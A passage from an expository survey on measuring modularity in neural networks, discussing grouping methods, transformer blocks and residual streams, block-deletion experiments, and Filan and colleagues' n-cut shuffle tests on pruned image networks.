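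Newman and Leicht define a group as a set of nodes with similar patterns of connection to the rest of the network, wherever those connections lead. Two waiters who serve the same tables would belong together by this definition even if they never spoke to each other. The definition covers both groups linked mostly within themselves and groups linked mostly to each other, and Newman and Leicht showed this by running the same algorithm on a network of each kind. The first was a network of friendships among the 34 members of a karate club that had split in two after a dispute. The algorithm's two groups matched the real factions perfectly. The second contained 112 common adjectives and nouns, with a link between any two that appeared side by side in *David Copperfield*. Adjectives mostly sit next to nouns, so most links run between the groups. The algorithm classified 89% of the words correctly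 without being told to look for this pattern.

By this definition, a fully connected layer is a perfect group if we count only whether an arc exists, because all its neurons receive arcs from the same neurons and send arcs to the same neurons. But this result, like the n-cut of m, follows from the network's design, so we learn nothing about training from either.

In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) take the layers as given and group neurons within each layer that have similar connections. They argue that methods built for assortative networks are inappropriate here because units in the same layer connect only through the layers before and after them.

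The method first trains the network with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. It then replaces the weights with a yes-or-no record, in which an arc exists if the absolute value of its weight reaches a threshold. It describes each group in a layer by the share of the layer's neurons that belong to it, the probability that an arc into the group comes from each neuron in the previous layer, and the probability that an arc out of the group goes to each neuron in the next layer.

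Nobody knows these probabilities or the membership of the groups in advance, and each would be easy to work out from the other. Watanabe and colleagues therefore use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure that alternates between the two. One step estimates how likely each neuron is to belong to each group:

chance that a neuron is in group c ∝ share of neurons in c × c's probabilities for all the arcs the neuron has, multiplied together

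The other step recalculates each group's description, weighting each neuron by its probability of belonging to the group. Watanabe and colleagues repeat the two steps 200 times from each of ten random starts, keep the result that fits the arcs best, and put each neuron in its most likely group.

This can work quickly, as it does in the middle layer of the twelve-neuron network. With a threshold of 0.5, only the arcs of strength 1 remain, so each left neuron has two arcs from the left inputs and two to the left outputs. Suppose we first guess that each left neuron has a 60% chance of being in group 1 and each right neuron a 40% chance. Group 1 then has a probability of 0.3 for each left input and 0.2 for each right input, and the same for the outputs, while group 2 has the reverse. The probabilities of a left neuron's four arcs multiply to 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, under group 1 and 0.2⁴, or 0.0016,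 under group 2, so its chance of being in group 1 rises to 84%, and to 99.8% after one more round.

With a threshold of 0.05, all the arcs survive and every neuron in the layer has the same connections. Nothing distinguishes left from right, so the method has no basis for dividing the layer. The choice of threshold can therefore determine whether there are any groups to find.

Using arcs in both directions also avoids a weakness in Newman and Leicht's earlier algorithm for directed networks. *Detecting groups of similar components in complex networks* (2008) shows that the algorithm fails when one group has no outgoing links, as is the case for the output layer of a neural network.

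### What the method recovers

Watanabe and colleagues tested the method on data with a known structure. They built three separate networks with random weights, each with 15 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and 15 outputs. They ran random inputs through all three, merged the results into one data set, and used it to train a new network with 45 neurons in each layer. The new network's design did not separate the three problems. The method found three groups in each layer, and the links between groups formed three separate chains from input to output.

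They then connected the three original networks by adding between one and ten links. Each link joined a group of 15 neurons in one network to a group in the next layer of another, and so represented up to 225 connections between neurons. With up to seven added links, the method still recovered the groups almost correctly. With eight or more, groups in the same layer shared so many connections that the method could no longer tell them apart. Watanabe and colleagues judged this from drawings of the ten results and gave no error rate. They acknowledged that a quantitative evaluation would need a statistical test that did not yet exist.

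Each of the three original networks has only two links of its own, one from inputs to hidden neurons and one from hidden neurons to outputs, for a total of six. After seven links are added between the networks, most of the connections cross from one network to another, if all the links are different and about equally strong. An analyst looking for groups with few outside connections would then have little reason to divide the system into three. The method can still find the groups because it relies on each one having a distinctive pattern of connections, even if the groups aren't separate.

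That makes the method good at simplifying a diagram, since one node can stand for fifteen neurons with the same role, but it doesn't make the parts independent. With seven added links, an analyst who had a correct list of groups would still have to study the networks together.

When the parts are nearly separate, the two criteria lead to the same structure. In the twelve-neuron network, grouping by similar connections gives a left pair and a right pair in each layer. These six groups have no arcs inside them, so their n-cut is 6, the worst possible. But the links between groups join the left pairs into one chain and the right pairs into another, and these chains are the two tracks.

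Watanabe and colleagues also wanted to score their groups, but they say Q can't be applied directly to layered networks, so they change the graph first. In the new graph, the strength of the arc between two neurons is the number of other neurons that connect to both, so neurons in the same layer can have strong arcs to each other. If all 32 arcs of the twelve-neuron network count equally, the Q of its three layers rises from −0.375 to 0.27 in the new graph. The network is the same, so the higher score comes only from the new definition of an arc.

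In 300 training runs at each of several settings, networks with a higher Q on this new graph usually made smaller errors on new data. The correlation between Q and error was as strong as −0.61, but it was only 0.04 with the strongest penalty and the highest threshold. It also weakened from −0.58 when the inputs for the separate problems were independent to about zero when they were strongly dependent. On real statistics from 1,905 Japanese municipalities, it was −0.03. A high Q was therefore associated with good performance mainly when the task consisted of separate parts.

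A person could interpret some of the groups in the municipal network. One chain of groups estimated the numbers of single, nuclear-family and elderly households using only the working-age population, the number of general households and the number of executives. Watanabe and colleagues caution that such findings depend on the data and the analyst, and that only some groups were robust.

### What layers are good for

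Layers are useful because they give the order of computation, which neither criterion measures. Each layer's values depend only on those of the layer before, so an analyst can study the first few layers without knowing anything about the later ones. If a module spans many layers and exchanges signals with its neighbours at several depths, an analyst can't study it first without knowing about those neighbours.

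In a plain network, the values in any one layer are a complete intermediate state. Once the 256 neurons in a hidden layer have their values, the later layers can compute the answer without using the input again. An analyst can therefore record those 256 numbers and know that nothing else about the input reaches the output. They can also replace the numbers and observe exactly what the later layers do with them. The left pair of middle neurons in the twelve-neuron network isn't a complete intermediate state, because even the left outputs depend slightly on the right pair.

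Researchers who reject layers as modules still use them when testing groups of neurons. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* tested whether its groups mattered by disabling only the part of a group that lay in one hidden layer at a time. Disabling a whole group would have done a lot of damage in any case because the groups were so large, and early and late layers represent different kinds of information. Testing within one layer controlled for depth, while the connections between neurons determined the groups.

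A single layer is a complete state only if every signal passes through it. Skip connections carry signals past one or more layers, so this condition may not hold.

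## Whether transformer blocks do better than plain layers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a skip connection around every component. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every component adds its output to these lists instead of replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. The stream is a complete intermediate state if it is recorded for every token, but the output of a single component is not.

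### What a block contains

A transformer repeats one unit, the block, many times. (Most papers call a block a layer.) Each block has an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer. The attention layer consists of several heads, which copy information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. The feedforward layer handles each token separately. Its neurons take their inputs from the stream through input weights and add their results back to it through output weights. Writing h for the stream:

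h after attention = h + attention(h)

h after the block = h after attention + feedforward(h after attention)

Both layers first normalise the stream, which means rescaling its numbers to a standard overall size.

The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 blocks and a stream of width d = 768. Attention in each block has 12 heads that each handle 64 numbers, so it needs four d × d weight matrices. The feedforward layer has 4d neurons, or 3,072, each with d input weights and d output weights. A block therefore has 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights, about 7.1 million.

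### Drawn as a chain

The simplest way to draw the network is as a row of blocks, each passing the stream to the next. Each block has about 7.1 million weights inside but passes on only 768 numbers per token. If every arc counts as 1, including the 768 that carry the stream from one block to the next, the twelve blocks have an n-cut of 0.001 and a Q of 0.92, almost exactly the maximum for twelve groups. Stream arcs should arguably count for more, because they copy numbers in full while most trained weights are small fractions. But even if each stream arc counted fifty times as much as an average weight, the n-cut would rise only to 0.06.

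These scores don't depend on training, and a plain network can have them too if we redraw its graph. We split each neuron into a receiving node, which adds up the inputs, and a sending node, which holds the result, with one arc between them. We then group each layer's sending nodes with the next layer's receiving nodes. In a plain network 768 neurons wide, such a group has 589,824 weights inside and only 768 arcs at each border. The n-cut is low because the borders are where numbers are simply passed along, and any layered network has such places.

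Another fault of the chain is that its stream nodes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, mixing its 768 numbers into 768 new ones, and rotate the matrices around it to match. The model would behave the same, but the arcs between the stream and the neurons would all have different strengths, so the n-cut could change, as it can when ReLU weights are rescaled.

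### Drawn with virtual weights

In the chain, each block seems to deal only with its neighbours. But the stream that reaches block 12 still contains whatever block 1 added, unless a block in between has cancelled it. Since the stream is a plain sum, one can work out how strongly any component feeds any later one by multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one. Elhage and colleagues call the results virtual weights. For two feedforward neurons in different blocks:

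virtual weight from neuron i to neuron j = sum over the d numbers in the stream of (i's output weight × j's input weight)

Suppose the stream has only two numbers. If neuron i has output weights (1, 0) and neuron j has input weights (0.6, 0.8), the virtual weight is 0.6. If i's output weights are (0.8, −0.6) instead, the products are 0.48 and −0.48, so the virtual weight is zero and the neurons have no direct effect on each other, although both use both numbers. Rotating the stream leaves every virtual weight unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer virtual weights to the arcs of the chain.

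The graph can also leave out the stream and keep only the feedforward neurons as nodes. The 3,072 neurons in a block then have no arcs to one another, because they all compute at the same step. Each has an arc to every feedforward neuron in every later block, so each pair of blocks has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, arcs between them. Twelve blocks form 66 pairs, which gives the graph about 623 million arcs, eleven times the number of weights in the feedforward layers.

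In this graph, a block scores exactly as badly as a layer of a plain network, because all its arcs leave it. Runs of blocks do much worse than runs of plain layers. The table compares runs of blocks with runs of layers in the twelve-layer plain network from the previous section, assuming that the average arc strength is the same between every pair of blocks.

| Division | Plain layers: n-cut | Plain layers: Q | Blocks with virtual weights: n-cut | Blocks with virtual weights: Q |
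|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve singles | 12 | −0.09 | 12 | −0.08 |
| Six runs of two | 2.67 | 0.38 | 5.45 | −0.08 |
| Four runs of three | 1.07 | 0.48 | 3.27 | −0.07 |
| Three runs of four | 0.54 | 0.48 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Two runs of six | 0.18 | 0.41 | 1.09 | −0.05 |

With virtual weights, every block in a run has arcs leaving the run, not just the blocks at its two ends, so a longer run has more arcs leaving it as well as more inside. Every division of the blocks has a Q below zero, so the same blocks score close to the best possible in the chain and the worst possible here.

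The 9.4 million arcs between two blocks are far from independent. They all pass through a stream of 768 numbers, so the table of virtual weights has a rank of at most 768. Every row is therefore a mixture of the same 768 patterns. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a bottleneck. By the middle of a 50-block model, the earlier blocks contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

This crowding creates arcs that serve no purpose. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but seldom exactly so. If neurons used unrelated directions, the average virtual weight would be about 3% of the largest possible. Over the 3,072 neurons in a later block, these accidental arcs would add up to the equivalent of about 88 full-strength arcs. If a neuron had five strong, useful connections to that block, most of its total arc strength would therefore still come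 from accidental arcs, and n-cut would count them along with the useful ones.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show that large accidental weights occur. They trained a one-block transformer with a stream of width 256 and wrote out the virtual weights among its tokens, its outputs and the features of its feedforward layer (features are patterns of activity, used here in place of neurons). This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70% of weights with the least measured effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a final training loss near 3.3 nats. Removing the same number of weights by size did far more damage. A graph that uses the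 absolute size of a virtual weight as the strength of an arc therefore relies on a poor measure of importance.

The graph of feedforward neurons also leaves out attention, which holds a third of a block's weights. Adding attention gives a block some internal arcs, because its feedforward neurons receive what its heads have just added to the stream. But arcs inside blocks still make up only 2.8% of the total, against 8.3% expected by chance. This count has one node for each of the 768 numbers that a block's heads copy, and leaves out the weights that determine which tokens they copy from. Some models have no arcs inside blocks. In the Pythia family, studied in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), attention and feedforward layers run side by side, so neither receives the other's output within the same block.

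Arcs through attention have no fixed strength either, since how much a head copies from one token to another depends on the text. Normalisation also makes the strength of every arc vary. It divides by the current size of the stream, so the same virtual weight has less effect when the stream is large.

### Blocks as parallel branches

*Branch Specialization*, a 2021 article in the online journal Distill, offers a third picture. A branch is a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to information passing alongside it. The article argues that because residual blocks are combined by addition, one can think of them "to some extent" as branches running side by side, with low-rank connections between them through the sum. It reports that blocks typically specialise in very deep residual networks such as the image classifier ResNet-152, and suggests this is because a layer's exact depth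 matters little in such a network.

Writing out three blocks shows how much the qualification covers. If x is the input and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the functions that the blocks compute, then

output = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)))

The blocks would be fully parallel if the output were x + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + f₃(x). This would also fit Salatiello's formal definition, in which each module processes the input and another function combines their results, often as a weighted sum. The less f₂ and f₃ respond to what earlier blocks have added, the closer a real network comes to this form.

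Networks with fewer, wider steps can perform almost as well as deeper ones. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer image classifier that runs ten functions in parallel within each block. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, against 6.37% for a conventional 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. An 8-layer version with 23 parallel functions had an error rate of 7.37%, so some depth still helped. But these networks had parallel functions throughout training, so they are weaker evidence about how a network trained as a sequence uses its blocks.

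### Deleting and reordering blocks

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) removed parts of trained networks. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer network without skip connections reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. They also deleted single blocks from a 54-block residual network, leaving the skip connections in place. Deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect, and deleting any other block made no noticeable difference. The error rose smoothly as they shuffled more blocks.

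Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. A signal can pass through or around each of the 54 blocks, giving 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. They found that almost all of the training signal came from paths through only 5 to 17 blocks. Deleting ten blocks leaves 0.04% of the paths through 27 blocks, the average length, but about a third of the paths through five. The error rate was around 20% with ten blocks deleted, compared with 6.1% for an intact network of this size, and performance collapsed with twenty deleted.

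These paths interact, though, so they are not separate networks. In the formula above, f₃ is nonlinear and acts on a sum, so its output is not the sum of its outputs for each term alone. Deleting f₁ changes the input to f₃ on every path that remains. The path count explains why some paths remain after a deletion, but the experiment shows that the remaining blocks tolerate the changed input.

Transformers also tolerate the deletion of most single blocks. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the experiment on a transformer and found that only the first block was crucial. Lad and colleagues deleted each block, and swapped each pair of neighbours, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 blocks. They tested the altered models on a million tokens of text without retraining them. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except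 when the change involved the first block or, in Pythia, swapped the last two. Changes to the first block were catastrophic. Swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting a block.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes to the middle of Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 blocks. They skipped a stretch of blocks, ran it in reverse or random order, or ran its blocks in parallel, giving each the same input and averaging the results. Each change gradually lowered performance on most tests. Random order did less harm than reversal, and both did less than skipping. Performance fell most on maths word problems, and running blocks in parallel ruined it. Repeating the parallel stretch, with the averaged result as the new input, improved performance considerably, which suggests that blocks depend on each other's results.

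Longer runs of blocks are harder to move. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) swapped neighbouring groups of one, two, four or eight blocks. Swapping single blocks made little difference except near the input, but swapping groups of eight in the middle reduced an ordinary model to random performance. Models that had gained blocks gradually during training still did better than chance. Both kinds of model have the same connections through the stream, so how much a run of blocks depends on its position is partly a result of training.

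### Stages of inference

The order of blocks could matter over long stretches because blocks at different depths do different work. Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The earliest blocks combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features of the text. From about halfway, blocks turn these features into predictions of the next token. The last block or so sharpens the prediction by removing features that no longer help.

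Several measurements fit this account. Early heads pay more attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. When Lad and colleagues applied the model's output step to the stream partway through, the intermediate prediction got little closer to the final one before the midpoint. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear after the midpoint, followed by more neurons that lower it. But Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and say stages can overlap. They identified the stages by what blocks do at each depth, so a stage could be a functional module without being a structural one.

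*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also divides the work by depth. Early blocks predict common tokens as a statistical guess, which later blocks revise. Predictions of function words settle early, while recalled facts and reasoning need later blocks. But Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that models did not rely more on later blocks for harder maths problems or for questions that required more steps. The two results are compatible if the kind of token affects how soon a prediction settles but the difficulty of the question doesn't.

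### Independence or redundancy

A transformer may keep its prediction after losing a block for at least two reasons. Suppose the correct token leads its nearest rival by ten points, and ten blocks each contribute one. Deleting a block leaves a lead of nine, so the prediction stays the same. The blocks are independent if each uses a different clue, and an analyst can then study them separately, but they are redundant if they all use the same one. Deleting a single block gives the same result in both cases.

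Sun and colleagues tried to separate the two by replacing the middle blocks with copies of the centre one. This should have done little harm if the blocks were interchangeable, but it did more harm than any other change, and performance soon fell to chance. They conclude that middle blocks do different things, which is probably right. But the result could have another cause, because adding nearly the same output to the residual stream many times could push it far outside its usual range even if the original blocks were alike.

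Csordás and colleagues measured dependence more directly. They skipped one block of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten maths problems and recorded how much each later block's contribution changed. Skipping a block in the second half changed later blocks much less than skipping one in the first half, yet the second-half blocks mattered just as much for the prediction. This suggests independence rather than redundancy, since skipping a redundant block should have little effect on the output. Ten problems is a small sample, but taking the largest change at any token should make dependence easier to find.

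Blocks in the first half were less independent and seem to build on one another. Some blocks also undo what earlier blocks wrote, because much of what they add points against the current contents of the residual stream. A virtual weight between two distant blocks can therefore overstate their connection if a block in between has erased the signal.

Work from 2026 gives reasons to be careful about calling transformer blocks redundant. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares the stream with a null baseline and attributes its redundancy across depth to the architecture rather than a fault in training. Simple geometry can also make streams look similar. If the starting stream and each of 80 blocks contributed equally large vectors in unrelated directions, the streams before and after the last block would have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means the same direction, even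 though that block had added something entirely new. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) warns that similar representations don't establish that blocks are functionally redundant. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that the blocks that appear redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to calibrate the measurement.

The harm done by deleting a block depends on the model's architecture as well as on what the block has learned. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single blocks from models that normalise the residual stream at different points. Removing early blocks did more harm in Keel, a model that uses a form of normalisation after each component's output is added to the stream, than in one that normalises before each component.

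A block may be useful even if a model can work without it. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of a language model's loss due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to depth, so doubling the number of blocks would about halve that part. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) cites work in which up to half the blocks of some models could be removed with light retraining. Retraining lets the remaining blocks take over lost functions, so this doesn't show that the removed blocks did nothing. The paper's own method makes a model smaller by grouping blocks into communities, which can include blocks that aren't adjacent, and fusing them. Such a community is useful for compression if its members can replace one another, whereas the members of a natural module depend on one another.

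A second measurement by Csordás and colleagues is a better guide to that kind of group. They subtracted one block's contribution from the input of each later block separately, which isolates the direct effect of one block on another. They found a few strongly linked pairs, whereas the table assumes that connections are spread evenly, and the two blocks in a pair were not always close together in depth. A natural module in a transformer could therefore include parts of several distant blocks, and a search limited to single blocks or runs of consecutive blocks would miss it.

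## What the test finds in trained networks

Other researchers had grouped the neurons of trained networks, but Filan and colleagues note that the earlier papers they cite did not compare trained networks with untrained ones or with shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues made both comparisons, in a 2020 paper and in the 2021 paper that superseded it. Most of their networks were the small ones described earlier, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and most of their results are for networks in which pruning had set 90% of the weights to zero.

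### Four groups

The 2020 paper *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used three collections of small images: MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing, in the same format as the digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs, which the researchers shrank and converted to grey). For each collection, they trained ten networks in the ordinary way and ten with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. They then divided each pruned network into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled copies.

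| Images | Dropout | n-cut | n-cut of copies | Strength leaving a group | Same, in copies | Networks below all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 52% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
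| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 46% | 50% | 9 of 10 |

The percentages are the n-cut divided by four. Even in the best row, where the n-cut is 1.726 before rounding, 43% of a group's arc strength leaves it on average. Arcs inside a group count twice towards its volume, so a group at this average has one and a half times as much strength crossing its border as inside it. Anyone studying one of these groups would need to know a lot about the other three. In the twelve-neuron example, the tracks lose only 9% of their arc strength.

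Untrained networks of the same size scored between 2.3 and 2.45, or roughly 60%. In the best row, training and pruning together lowered the share from about 60% to 43%. The shuffled copies are at 50%, so more than half of the improvement comes from having many zeros and a few large weights, regardless of their position. The arrangement of the weights accounts for the remaining seven percentage points.

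Networks can pass the shuffle test and still be, in the paper's words, "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", because the shuffled copies of a network all have nearly the same n-cut. Their standard deviation is about 0.017, so a slightly lower n-cut is enough to put the trained network below all 320 of them. Most of the digit networks trained without dropout passed on a difference of 50% against 51%.

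The photograph networks trained without dropout mostly failed, with only one of the ten scoring below all its copies. Five scored above all of theirs, which means that almost any random arrangement of their weights would have been easier to divide than the one training produced. Before pruning, all ten had scored above all their copies. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the failures, because the photograph networks trained with dropout classified new images no better, at about 42% correct, and nine of those ten passed. The 2021 paper does not include these networks.

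The results for these networks depend heavily on the number of groups, and nearly reverse when the algorithm divides each network into two groups instead of four. With two groups, eighteen of the twenty photograph networks passed, but none of the forty digit and clothing networks did, probably because the algorithm divided those by depth.

### Pruning, dropout and weight penalties

In 2021 Filan and colleagues switched to twelve groups and 50 shuffled copies, and trained five networks with each method. They also tried L1 and L2 penalties on weight size. Their MNIST results were as follows.

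| Training | n-cut before pruning | Copies | Passed | n-cut after pruning | Copies | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Pruning lowers the n-cut mainly because a graph with fewer edges is easier to divide. It lowered the n-cut of the ordinary networks by 1.14 and that of the shuffled copies by 0.98.

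Dropout, by contrast, lowered the n-cut of the pruned networks by 0.53 while the copies' score rose slightly, so it must have changed where the strong weights are. This is surprising, because dropout should encourage a neuron to spread its weight over many others instead of relying on a few that might be switched off. The 2020 paper lists the reason among its open questions.

With dropout and pruning, the Fashion-MNIST networks averaged 8.11, against 9.13 for their copies. That means 68% of a group's strength leaves it, compared with 76% in the copies. (These shares are higher than the ones for four groups because smaller groups have more of the network outside them.)

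Without pruning, the differences are much smaller. The ordinary digit networks all passed with twelve groups, but their groups lost 84% of their strength, compared with 85% for the copies' groups. With four groups, only one of ten unpruned digit networks passed.

Networks trained with the L1 penalty failed badly. After pruning, their n-cut was close to the 10.2 to 10.4 of untrained networks, while their shuffled copies were the easiest to divide in the table. The clothing networks behaved the same way. Under the L2 penalty, only some networks passed, and the researchers had already excluded those with detached fragments. Whether a trained network passes the test therefore depends a good deal on how it was trained, and penalties of this kind are common in practice.

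### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs, and the next layer's filters take those maps as input. Filan and colleagues made each channel a node. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights connecting them (nine weights in their smallest network). They left out the input and the final fully connected layers.

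That smallest network had three layers of 64 channels. None of the forty networks of this size passed after pruning, whether trained on digits or clothing, with or without dropout or penalties. In the networks without a weight penalty, pruning lowered the n-cut a little but lowered the copies' n-cut more. Before pruning, the L2 penalty was the only setting that reliably produced passing networks, and all ten trained with it passed. Pruning reversed this result and raised the average n-cut on the digits from 8.05 to 10.75.

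They next trained a deeper design, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10. When they used both dropout and pruning, nine of ten networks passed by a wide margin, with average n-cuts of 6.1 to 6.3 against about 8.0 for the copies. Only one of the forty VGG networks trained in other ways passed. It was one of five trained with dropout and an L2 penalty but no pruning, which is much closer to how people normally train such a network.

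Finally, they took six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies.

| Network | n-cut | n-cut of copies | Strength leaving a group | Same, in copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% | 68% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 61% | 64% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 66% | 71% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 53% | 53% |
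| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24% | 24% |

Five of the six scored below all their copies, and Inception-V3 scored below 99 of its 100. These are the largest networks in the study, and nobody had pruned them or trained them to be modular, so they are the best evidence that the effect isn't confined to toy problems.

But the effect is tiny in the networks with the lowest scores. ResNet-50 lies about 60 standard deviations below the average of its copies, yet its groups lose only half a percentage point less of their strength than the copies' groups do. ResNet-18 has a five-point advantage but lies only about two standard deviations below its copies' average, because those copies vary more. The number of standard deviations is a poor guide to how separate the groups are.

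The shuffled copies of ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 score almost as low as the originals, so most of the low score must come from something that shuffling preserves. Filan and colleagues suggest that Inception-V3 scores low because its engineers gave it a modular architecture. Depth could also lower the score. If 48 layers had equally strong arcs between neighbours, dividing them into twelve runs of four would give an n-cut of 2.8, even without training. ResNet-50 has about that many layers, but its skip connections and unequal layers make the comparison rough.

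All these networks classify images, and Filan and colleagues leave other domains as an open question. We can't assume the numbers hold for language models, because a transformer's score depends heavily on how we draw its graph.

### Whether learning produces the groups

Training might lower the n-cut simply because thousands of small adjustments tend to arrange weights this way, whatever the data. To check, Filan and colleagues made 60,000 images out of random pixels and gave each a random label from 0 to 9. Networks trained on these images stayed at 10% accuracy, which is chance. Before pruning, their average n-cut was about 10.3, the same as in untrained networks. After pruning, it was 9.34, compared with 9.33 for the copies. None of the ten networks passed the test, nor did any of another ten trained with dropout.

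Perhaps those networks just needed more time. The researchers therefore ran a version with 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20, or roughly 469,000 adjustments, and the n-cut before pruning was still about 10.3. (The earlier paper, which used four groups, is less clear-cut here. Four of its twenty networks from this experiment passed after pruning.)

They then made the labels memorisable by cutting the random images to 3,000 and showing them in the same order on every pass. All ten networks without dropout memorised every label and passed the shuffle test, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. Dropout made memorising harder, and only six of the ten networks trained with it passed.

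So the groups seem to come from learning something, and not just from the network being adjusted many times. But networks that memorised noise scored about as well as networks that had learned to recognise clothing (8.69) or digits (8.88). Random labels have no sub-tasks or general features to discover, so an n-cut in this range can't be a sign that a network has broken its problem into meaningful parts.

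Comparing the ordinary shuffle with the stricter one, which leaves every zero in place, separates the effect of which arcs survive pruning from the effect of the surviving weights' sizes. For digit networks trained with dropout and divided into four groups, the trained networks averaged 1.84, the strictly shuffled copies 1.90 and the ordinarily shuffled copies 2.04, so about two thirds of the trained networks' advantage comes from which arcs survived.

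Without dropout, the choice of surviving arcs didn't help. The strictly shuffled copies of the digit networks averaged 2.07, slightly worse than the ordinary copies, so the trained networks' advantage came entirely from the sizes of the weights.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports that the networks in this experiment were more clusterable than their topology would predict "in all cases", but the tables in its appendix show exceptions. Nine of the ten digit networks trained with dropout scored below all their strictly shuffled copies, as did seven of the ten trained without it. None of the ten clothing networks trained without dropout did, though all ten had passed the ordinary test.

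### Tasks that come in parts

If groups form because parts of a network work independently, tasks with independent parts should produce stronger groups. Filan and colleagues tested this by squeezing two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were chosen at random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A sensible way to find the sum is to read each half separately and combine the results at the end.

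After pruning, the networks that added digits had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their copies, and all five passed. The networks that saw the same digit twice averaged 8.92, against 9.04 for their copies, and three of five passed. With clothing in place of digits, the networks that added again had the larger advantage over their copies (0.41, against 0.35 for those that saw the same item twice), but their n-cut was higher, at 8.64 against 8.45. The results fit the prediction better on the comparison with copies than on the n-cut alone.

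Even the best of these scores, 8.46, is well above what two separate halves would give. Suppose a network consisted of two unconnected networks, each of which divided into six groups about as well as an ordinary digit network does. Interpolating between the published scores for four and seven groups gives an n-cut of around 7.4 for the whole. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that many strong arcs still ran between the halves of the network that scored 8.46.

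A similar experiment on the small convolutional networks, with the two images in separate input channels, gave weaker results. Adding made the networks slightly easier to divide, but again none passed after pruning.

The clearest success came from a mathematical task. The network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output the values of 512 polynomials. Each polynomial is the sum of some of the nine terms formed by multiplying 1, x or x² by 1, y or y². Every term except the constant appears in 256 of the polynomials, so a network can save computation by working out each term once and reusing it. Pruned networks averaged 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their copies, a bigger gap than for any of the pruned digit or clothing networks above. All the pruned networks passed, even with the L1 penalty, which had made every image network fail.

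Filan and colleagues had also started with a different idea, that separate regions of a network handle separate kinds of input. They mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If the idea were right, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either collection alone. It produced 7.96, between the 7.36 for lines and the 8.88 for digits. The 2020 paper did report lower scores for digits mixed with photographs, and concluded that the results were ambiguous. On this evidence, tasks with reusable steps promote groups more reliably than tasks with several kinds of input.

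### Stripping a network down to its parts

Nobody knows exactly which parts a good solution to digit recognition should have. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) avoided this difficulty by using logic problems. One had four yes-or-no inputs and four outputs. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs, so two unconnected networks could solve it.

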